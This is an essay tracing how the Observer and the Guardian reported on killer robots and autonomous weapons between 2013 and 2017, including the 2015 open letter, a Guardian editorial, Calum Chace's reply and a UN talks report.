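The Observer reported on killer robots on Sunday 24 February 2013, more than two years before the letter. In *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners*, Tracy McVeigh described academics, pressure groups and Nobel peace laureates who were about to launch a campaign for a ban. The article is easy to mistake for a Guardian one because the two papers shared a website, but an American site that reposted it as *Activists launch campaign against autonomous weapons* (2013) kept the Observer byline. ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also credited the Observer.

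McVeigh first cited Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield roboticist who co-founded ICRAC. Sharkey called autonomous weapons the next step from drones and expected them within the decade. He complained that scientists were developing them with almost no regulation and that few people were thinking about the moral and legal questions.

Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch objected to giving machines "the power to decide who lives and dies on the battlefield". He went on to talk about minimising civilian deaths, although without "on the battlefield" his phrase could describe a machine that rules over people. Many of the groups involved had already campaigned against cluster bombs and land mines, which have no intelligence. The campaigners objected to killer robots for much the same reason as land mines, which kill whoever steps on them without anyone having chosen that person.

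This is only weak evidence that the Observer chose to keep weapons and superintelligence apart. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk and Hawking gave the warnings that Gibbs later quoted in the same year, so in February 2013 McVeigh had no famous remark about the end of the human race to quote.

### The April 2015 editorial

By April 2015 journalists had several such remarks to choose from. On 13 April, as the experts' meeting in Geneva opened, the Guardian reported that Britain opposed a ban. In a statement to the paper, reproduced in Carrigan's *Who could object to a project that seeks to stop killer robots?* (2015), the Foreign Office said that humanitarian law already regulated these weapons sufficiently, that Britain was not developing any, and that British weapons "will always be under human oversight and control". The Guardian also mentioned work on "automatic target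 recognition", which a weapon needs in order to choose its own targets. The dispute was about the law and the government's assurances, not superintelligence.

The Guardian published an editorial in the same week, *The Guardian view on robots as weapons*. Calum Chace, a writer on AI who replied to it, gives it a different title on his website and dates it 14 April 2014, but the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2015. The editorial mentions a UN conference in Geneva "this week", and Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, dates that meeting 13 to 17 April 2015. States held their first such meeting in May 2014, so there was none in April 2014.

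The unsigned editorial defines killer robots much as the signatories later would, and is mostly about how close existing weapons already came to meeting that definition. It takes two examples from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report: a German system that protected bases in Afghanistan by detecting incoming fire and shooting back, and a South Korean border robot that could detect people two miles away and kill them. A human had to approve what the computer proposed, but often had as little as half a second to decide.

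This is a strong argument, because it shows how an army can keep a human involved and still leave the decision to the machine. A soldier with half a second to respond can do little except trust it. The Foreign Office could describe even this as "human oversight and control".

The writer's next example is weaker. Designers make some military aircraft so manoeuvrable that only a computer can keep them in the air, and the writer concludes from this that the "killer cyborg future" has already arrived. But the computer does not choose whom the aircraft attacks. By the letter's definition, such an aircraft is no more autonomous than a cruise missile, which also steers itself.

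The writer also concedes that machines have some ethical advantages. They cannot hate or lie about why they acted. If a drone acted wrongly, a programmer might "in theory" trace the inputs that led to the mistake and correct the program, while a human war criminal will lie even to himself. In practice, engineers can often trace a fault in rules that someone wrote by hand, but this is much harder when software has learned from examples how to recognise a target.

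The editorial comes closest to discussing superintelligence when the writer says that nobody had yet built weapons complex enough to decide for themselves when to deploy. "This may never happen," the writer adds, "but it would be unwise to bet that way." In the signatories' account, a person always sends the weapon out, and the machine then finds the victims. A weapon that chose when to fight would be outside human control in a much stronger sense.

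But the writer explains the danger by comparing it to trading software, which can overwhelm an economy in minutes because it is fast and powerful, even though it is far less capable than people at nearly everything else. The Guardian had therefore warned of a kind of loss of control three months before the letter, and its argument required only that software be fast. The FLI post makes a similar argument about weapons that react to one another too quickly for humans to step in.

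The writer ends the editorial by arguing that people are right to want to control robots, which may be autonomous but "cannot be morally responsible as humans must be". The signatories did not mention responsibility in their letter.

### Chace's reply

Chace had just published *Pandora's Brain* (2015), a novel about AI. In a reply printed in the Guardian, he challenged the claim that robots can never be morally responsible. He said this might stop being true if people built machines that matched or exceeded humans in every cognitive ability. He cited surveys in which about half of AI researchers thought this could happen before 2050.

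Here the Guardian did publish an argument that connected killer robots with machines at least as clever as people. Chace argued that such machines might become fit to take responsibility for killing, which would weaken the editorial's case for keeping humans in charge. He did not warn that they would turn on their makers.

Whether he was right depends partly on whether intelligence is enough for moral responsibility. A machine that matched people in every cognitive respect could presumably follow a moral argument and foresee the results of its actions. It is less clear that anyone could punish it, or that a victim's family would accept its guilt in place of an officer's. Even if some machines could be morally responsible, the signatories' later worry about warlords would remain, because warlords could still buy simpler weapons that could not be.

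Chace thought other dilemmas would arise long before 2050. He asked whether wars between robots would be better than human slaughter, and who should pull the trigger once robots can tell fighters from bystanders better than soldiers can. Both questions could arise without superintelligence. Robot wars would clearly be better if robots fought only each other, but the signatories pointed out that sparing soldiers also makes it easier to go to war. The second question is harder for supporters of a ban, because keeping a human in charge might then lead to more civilian deaths.

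Chace also praised the Guardian for having "resisted the temptation" to illustrate the piece with a Terminator. His post includes photographs, presumably those the paper used, of a German drone in Afghanistan and an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. In July the Guardian did use a Terminator for Gibbs's report, though the April pictures show that it could easily have found a more suitable image.

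### The Observer and the July letter

The letter came out on a Monday, so the Observer could not cover it in print until Sunday 2 August. By then the Guardian had published three pieces about it. A limited search found no Observer article on the letter that summer. If the Observer published none, it was most likely because the story was old by Sunday and readers of the two papers' shared website had already seen it.

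John Naughton, who wrote about technology for the Observer, was an obvious person to write about autonomous weapons. Two of the columns he posted on his blog in 2015 are about other subjects, computer error (Memex 1.1's *Really neat innovation from MIT*) and ad-blocking (Memex 1.1's *The 2015 Bad Taste Award*). He wrote many more, so these two don't show whether he covered autonomous weapons that year.

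The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' survey of press coverage does not settle the matter either. The Observer it lists is the New York paper of that name. It also lists the Sarnia Observer, a Canadian paper that ran a syndicated story about Hawking's Reddit session under the headline "Stephen Hawking warns against rise of AI machines".

Robert Pattillo, an intern at Human Rights Watch, compiled the survey. The articles are in 41 languages, with 326 in Spanish, 180 in French and 152 in Russian. The survey is good evidence that the letter attracted attention around the world, but weaker evidence of how many journalists looked into the subject, because many outlets ran versions of the same stories from the news agencies AP and AFP.

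Pattillo listed the articles without classifying what they said, so his totals cannot show how many mentioned superintelligence. Counting headlines about a robot takeover would miss articles like Gibbs's, which included Musk's and Hawking's warnings but did not mention a takeover in its headline. The campaign wrote in its summary that much of the coverage focused on famous signatories, and that some articles mentioned the ban on blinding lasers or the 70th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The summary does not mention superintelligence, but the campaign wanted a treaty, so it had little reason to draw attention to articles about a robot uprising.

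### The October report

The Guardian's *UN delay could open door to robot wars, say experts* (2015) appeared on 6 October. It is about diplomacy and does not discuss superintelligence, although "robot wars" sounds like science fiction. Its main sources are Sharkey and Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions.

Sharkey was worried about limiting the talks to "emerging" technologies, as Britain and the United States wanted. China wanted them to cover "existing and emerging" ones. He thought the British and Americans were ostensibly protecting defensive weapons such as the Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. But a weapon that is still emerging when negotiations start may be in service before they end, and it would then fall outside the ban. A government could therefore keep its new weapons by negotiating slowly.

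This objection is more specific than the complaint that a ban would come too late. Walsh had answered that complaint by pointing out that states banned land mines long after armies began to use them. They could do so because the treaty covered mines that already existed. It could not have covered those mines under the wording that worried Sharkey.

Besides the South Korean sentry robot, the report describes other nearly autonomous weapons. Israel was placing machine-gun turrets on its border with Gaza to target infiltrators automatically. Britain's experimental Taranis jet could fly itself and identify and locate enemies, and a defence minister had said it had "almost no need for operator input". But the reporter writes that no fully autonomous weapons were yet in use, which is hard to reconcile with the Israeli turrets unless a human still gave the order to fire.

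Heyns said companies were investing heavily in the weapons and would want a return, so without an early ban it would be extremely hard to get the genie back in the bottle. His genie was an industry that governments could not easily shut down, unlike Musk's demon, which was a machine that its makers could not control.

Sharkey gave two reasons for a ban besides urgency. He said that no software could tell civilians from military targets, and that people should not delegate the decision to kill to a machine, "full stop". Better software would remove the first objection, as Chace expected, but not the second, so Sharkey could still oppose the weapons even if they became more accurate than soldiers. He would then need to explain why the principle was worth the extra civilian deaths, which he does not do in the report.

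The reporter's two sentences on the July letter seem to rely on the Guardian's earlier coverage. They give the first day's figure of more than 1,000 AI researchers and repeat Gibbs's mistaken claim that the signatories predicted more deaths.

But the reporter leaves out Musk, Hawking and Wozniak, along with their predictions about AI in general. In July the Guardian had connected the letter to superintelligence only through these three men and a picture, so without them the connection disappears. By October the letter was also no longer the main news, and famous names mattered less in an article about the wording of a UN mandate than in one announcing an open letter.

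Sharkey told the paper that critics called the CCW "a graveyard for good ideas", and he feared the talks would run into a fourth year. Heyns was more hopeful, and said states had sent senior representatives and the meetings were a necessary step. The report also mentions a possible treaty outside the UN, like the one on cluster bombs, though some of the major producers would probably not join it. Sharkey was right to fear delay, since the talks had still not produced binding rules ten years later.

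### Superintelligence without weapons

In November 2015 the Observer ran a long article by Charles Arthur, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2015), about what robots and AI might do to jobs. Arthur begins with a Bank of America Merrill Lynch report that forecast the loss of up to 35% of jobs in Britain and 47% in the United States. The article does not mention the July letter or autonomous weapons.

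Chace, now a source, points out that the United States had 21 million horses in 1900 and only 3 million by 1960, while people who lost farm jobs learned other work. Arthur asks whether people might be the horses this time. Chace feared that whoever owned the AI would own everything else, so humanity would split into a few "gods" and the rest. The machines in this scenario can do all human work but still obey their owners, so the danger resembles the letter's fear of dictators with obedient weapons rather than superintelligence risk.

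Arthur describes a small drone from MIT that flew through a wood at 48 km/h, avoiding the trees with only its onboard processors. He uses it to show how fast the technology was improving, then turns to burger cooking, legal research and email. He could easily have brought weapons in, since Russell had pointed to similarly agile quadcopters as one part of a future weapon.

In December the papers' website carried *Robot panic peaked in 2015* (2015). The summary under the headline says that experts "from Elon Musk to Stephen Hawking" had warned of the havoc robots could cause "the economy and humanity". It combines two fears, unemployment and human extinction, and omits the weapons letter that both men had signed that summer. The article opens with the chess computer Deep Blue and the threat to jobs. It also includes Wozniak's prediction that computers would "get rid of the slow humans" to run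 companies more efficiently. He made that prediction in March, and in July the Guardian reported that he had changed his mind and now thought robots would treat people as pets.

The Observer gave superintelligence much more attention in June 2016, when Tim Adams interviewed Bostrom. The headline quoted Bostrom's comparison of humanity to children playing with a bomb. The bomb stands for AI itself, so the headline uses a weapon to describe a danger that does not depend on anyone building weapons.

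The Guardian returned to killer robots in August 2017, when Musk and other founders of robotics and AI companies signed a second open letter, addressed to the UN. The paper published an editorial with "on the loose" in its title, a phrase that suggests an escaped machine but could also describe weapons that have spread to too many people. Philip Ball's column had a more definite title, *We can't ban killer robots – it's already too late*. The April 2015 editorial had only asked whether it was already too late for a ban.
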